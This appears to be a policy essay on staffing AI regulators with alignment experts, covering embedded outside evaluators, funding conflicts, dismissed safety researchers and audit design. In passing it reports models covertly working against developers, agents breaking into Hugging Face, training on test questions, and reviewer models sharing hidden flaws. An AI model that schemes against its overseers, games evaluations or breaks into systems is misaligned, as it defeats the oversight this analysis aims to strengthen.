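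Delegation would be riskier for frontier AI than for aircraft. The FAA's representatives check designs against detailed standards that engineers have refined over decades. By convention, for instance, a failure that would destroy an aircraft should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody has a comparable standard for the chance that a model will work against its developer, so an employee who signed off a model on AISI's behalf would be giving little more than a personal opinion. That employee would also depend on the developer for pay and shares.

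### Outside evaluators

Independent evaluators avoid that last problem because they don't work for the developer. Companies have used them for several years, and OpenAI, for instance, has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. In autumn 2026 the leading developers began to let evaluators work inside their companies.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started receiving "employee-like access". The company was also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise in frontier models and in how evaluations go wrong, and to own no equity in the company they evaluate. It aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand and what the company understands, and government hiring has a similar aim.

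OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four organisations on 16 November.

| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI | Notable condition |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what employees tell it |
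| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | How well internal alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, is a likely source of misaligned habits. This makes METR's assignment valuable, since failures in training may not appear in tests of the finished model. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's promise. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

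Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could see the company's internal messages. Employees often reveal problems that an outsider wouldn't think to ask about. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

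OpenAI has reasons to be careful with outsiders, who might leak trade secrets or details useful to criminals. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that evaluators need privacy too, because a developer who sees their unpublished test questions could spoil the test. A model trained on the questions might pass without being any safer.

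Developers also control much of what the public learns. OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Such a delay is normal in computer security and prevents attackers from using a flaw before the company has repaired it. Redactions are more troublesome because readers can't check the missing evidence. When Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's October assessment, METR could say so and say whether its findings depended on that evidence. OpenAI has given Apollo Research a similar right to explain the limits on its work, which *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls "meta-transparency".

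Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week pilot that begins in early December. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce controls its own report and will disclose which requests OpenAI refused. The full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce does not mention giving a copy to AISI, CAISI or the EU AI Office, so government experts may have to work from the redacted version.

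Outside investigators may not get all the data they need, even in a serious investigation. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company brought in two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research. In September the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked why OpenAI had given them data for only a limited period, and whether it had refused any of their requests. Any gaps in the data would also affect a regulator that relied on their findings.

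### Who pays evaluators, and who is left to hire

An evaluator that depends on developers for money has a reason to be lenient. METR's founder, posting as elizabethbarnes on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that METR had so far taken no payment from developers for running evaluations. METR says it is funded mainly by donations and accepts none from employees of frontier developers. AISI is one of its funders, so the British government already supports experts it doesn't employ. Transluce is also charging no fee for its pilot, although OpenAI is paying for the computing power.

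An evaluator that refuses a developer's money still depends on the developer for permission to return. Commercial ties can add to this dependence. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work for OpenAI, though he cites a report that Goodfire turned down an acquisition worth more than $5 billion. That refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI's researchers are still the main users of its findings.

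Using outside evaluators doesn't solve the shortage of experts. METR's founder wrote that METR has to compete with developers for staff, because developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. Sending equivalent teams to six developers at once would take 36 people, probably more than CAISI's entire staff. If these people left AISI or CAISI to do this work, governments would have more evaluators to consult but fewer experts of their own to judge the results.

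Nonprofits can attract some researchers whom governments can't, because they have no civil service pay scale or citizenship rule and their staff can usually publish more than CAISI's can. A government short of experts will get more help by funding nonprofits than by leaving the work to developers.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators inside a company also need its employees to speak freely. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It accused them of breaking clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

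Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR. METR was then investigating the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI's invitation, and he considered talking to METR part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI denied that the firings concerned safety or speaking out.

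The public evidence does not show who was right. OpenAI has not described the information involved or how the researchers mishandled it. A company can legitimately punish someone for sending an outsider material the outsider had no permission to see, even during an approved investigation. But Korbak's account is specific, and OpenAI's reply did not address it in any detail.

The episode could discourage other employees in either case. The three feared that OpenAI's handling of the dismissals had already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. An engineer who knows about a weak monitor may now wait for written permission before mentioning it to METR. NPR reports that under the November arrangements, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. Such a rule protects employees from accidental breaches,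 but it also means OpenAI learns who wanted to talk.

Employees would be just as reluctant to talk to government inspectors unless they had legal protection. The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that would also give CAISI $100 million, would forbid retaliation against AI whistleblowers. Such protection costs little and would help both outside and government experts.

### Licensed verifiers and government evaluators

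The same draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), would make outside evaluation a legal duty. A licensed "independent verification organization" would audit whether a developer complies with the act's rules on transparency and verification, and judge whether the developer's governance, monitoring and safeguards keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The draft defines risk controls as acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

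An accountant could check much of the compliance work. Private firms would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster and weigh it against benefits such as faster medical research, which is far harder. Two competent firms could easily reach opposite conclusions, and developers would prefer the more lenient firm. CAISI would analyse the audit reports and would need its own experts to notice if a verifier had become too generous.

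How auditors are chosen, paid and checked can affect how truthfully they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution, and auditors often reported false readings just below the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) tested a different system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

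Random assignment and central payment would be easy to adopt for AI audits. Repeating the measurements would be harder. An inspector can resample a chimney in an hour, but a second alignment assessment may take a skilled team weeks. Even so, verifiers would have good reason to be careful if CAISI repeated one audit in ten and could withdraw their licences.

Transformer reported in July that the draft had almost no chance in the current Congress, mainly because of a clause overriding state laws. A newer discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Government evaluators could tell a regulator what they saw without asking the developer to approve a report. But the government would have to hire them despite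 the same obstacles of pay, citizenship and conflict-of-interest law that already leave CAISI short of staff. Private verification needs fewer civil servants, so it is quicker to build, although CAISI would need at least a small expert team to supervise it.

### Do access and authority matter more?

Many critics of the present system would strengthen legal powers before adding experts. Transformer judged that CAISI had the right expertise but lacked money, authority and influence, and CAISI's evaluations seem to have mattered little when the government restricted Anthropic's models in June. AISI has far more staff, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe a 17-day interruption to its access that ten more alignment researchers would not have ended.

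This is a good argument about those two bodies as they stand, but not a general reason to put expertise second. The deterrence condition multiplies the penalty by the reviewers' ability to tell good work from bad, so if either is zero there is no deterrence. Authority mainly determines the penalty, while access and expertise together determine the difference between *p*₁ and *p*₀. An agency gains most by strengthening whichever of these is weakest. For CAISI this is probably authority. The EU AI Office already has wide powers to demand information and impose fines, so it would gain more from specialists.

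The 737 MAX also shows how a lack of expertise can keep a regulator from using its authority. The FAA could have refused to certify the aircraft or demanded more tests, but the engineers who needed to understand MCAS did not know enough about it to object.

### If developers can't tell, how could a regulator?

METR and Anthropic's researchers studied the same internal evidence about AI research at the company, and both remained uncertain. If a model's developers can't establish whether it is aligned, hiring some of them into government won't enable regulators to do so. A regulator might even make a guess seem more authoritative than it is.

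A regulator usually has to decide only whether the evidence supports the developer's claim, which is easier than determining whether a model is aligned. METR, for example, could judge that Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment, even though it did not know whether the models were misaligned. Similarly, a drug regulator can reject a badly designed trial without knowing whether the drug works.

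The objection is right that there are limits to what experts can achieve. Suppose that even the best reviewers flagged 35 per cent of inadequate alignment work and 20 per cent of sound work. Doing inadequate work would then raise a developer's chance of being flagged by only 15 percentage points, so the penalty would have to be at least 133 to deter a saving of 20. Reviewers would also miss 65 per cent of the inadequate work they examined.

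When the evidence can't settle whether a model is safe to release, the law has to assign the burden of proof. Uncertainty favours release if the regulator must prove the model dangerous to block it, and delay if the developer must first show that the risk is low. Experts can tell a minister how strong the evidence is, but choosing between these rules is a political decision.

### Can AI tools replace scarce experts?

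AI systems now do much of the work at the companies that build them. Anthropic, for example, relied on Claude to search its own transcripts for break-ins. A small agency might also use these systems to review safety evidence, because they can read far more than any team of officials.

A model that reads quickly may still judge poorly. It might stop at its first attempt, miss the key finding or rate its own output above better work by people. These weaknesses would matter a great deal in a safety review, where the important fact may be one odd transcript or a test that nobody ran. But models are improving quickly, and a regulator should expect them to take over more of the work.

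For now, AI tools change experts' work more than they reduce the need for experts. If 100 of a million transcripts show serious misbehaviour, a tool that catches 90 per cent of the bad cases and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest would leave people about 10,100 transcripts to check. At five minutes each, this would take one specialist 840 hours, or 21 working weeks, compared with about 83,000 hours to read everything without the tool. The agency would still need someone who can recognise the 90 real cases and consider the ten that the tool missed.

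Better AI tools may not narrow the expertise gap, because developers have them too and usually get the strongest models first. If an agency uses a developer's model to examine that developer's safety work on a successor, the two models may share a hidden flaw, which the reviewing model might overlook. Using models from several companies would reduce this risk, but someone would still have to test whether those models were reliable. Governments already find it hard to hire people who can design such evaluations.
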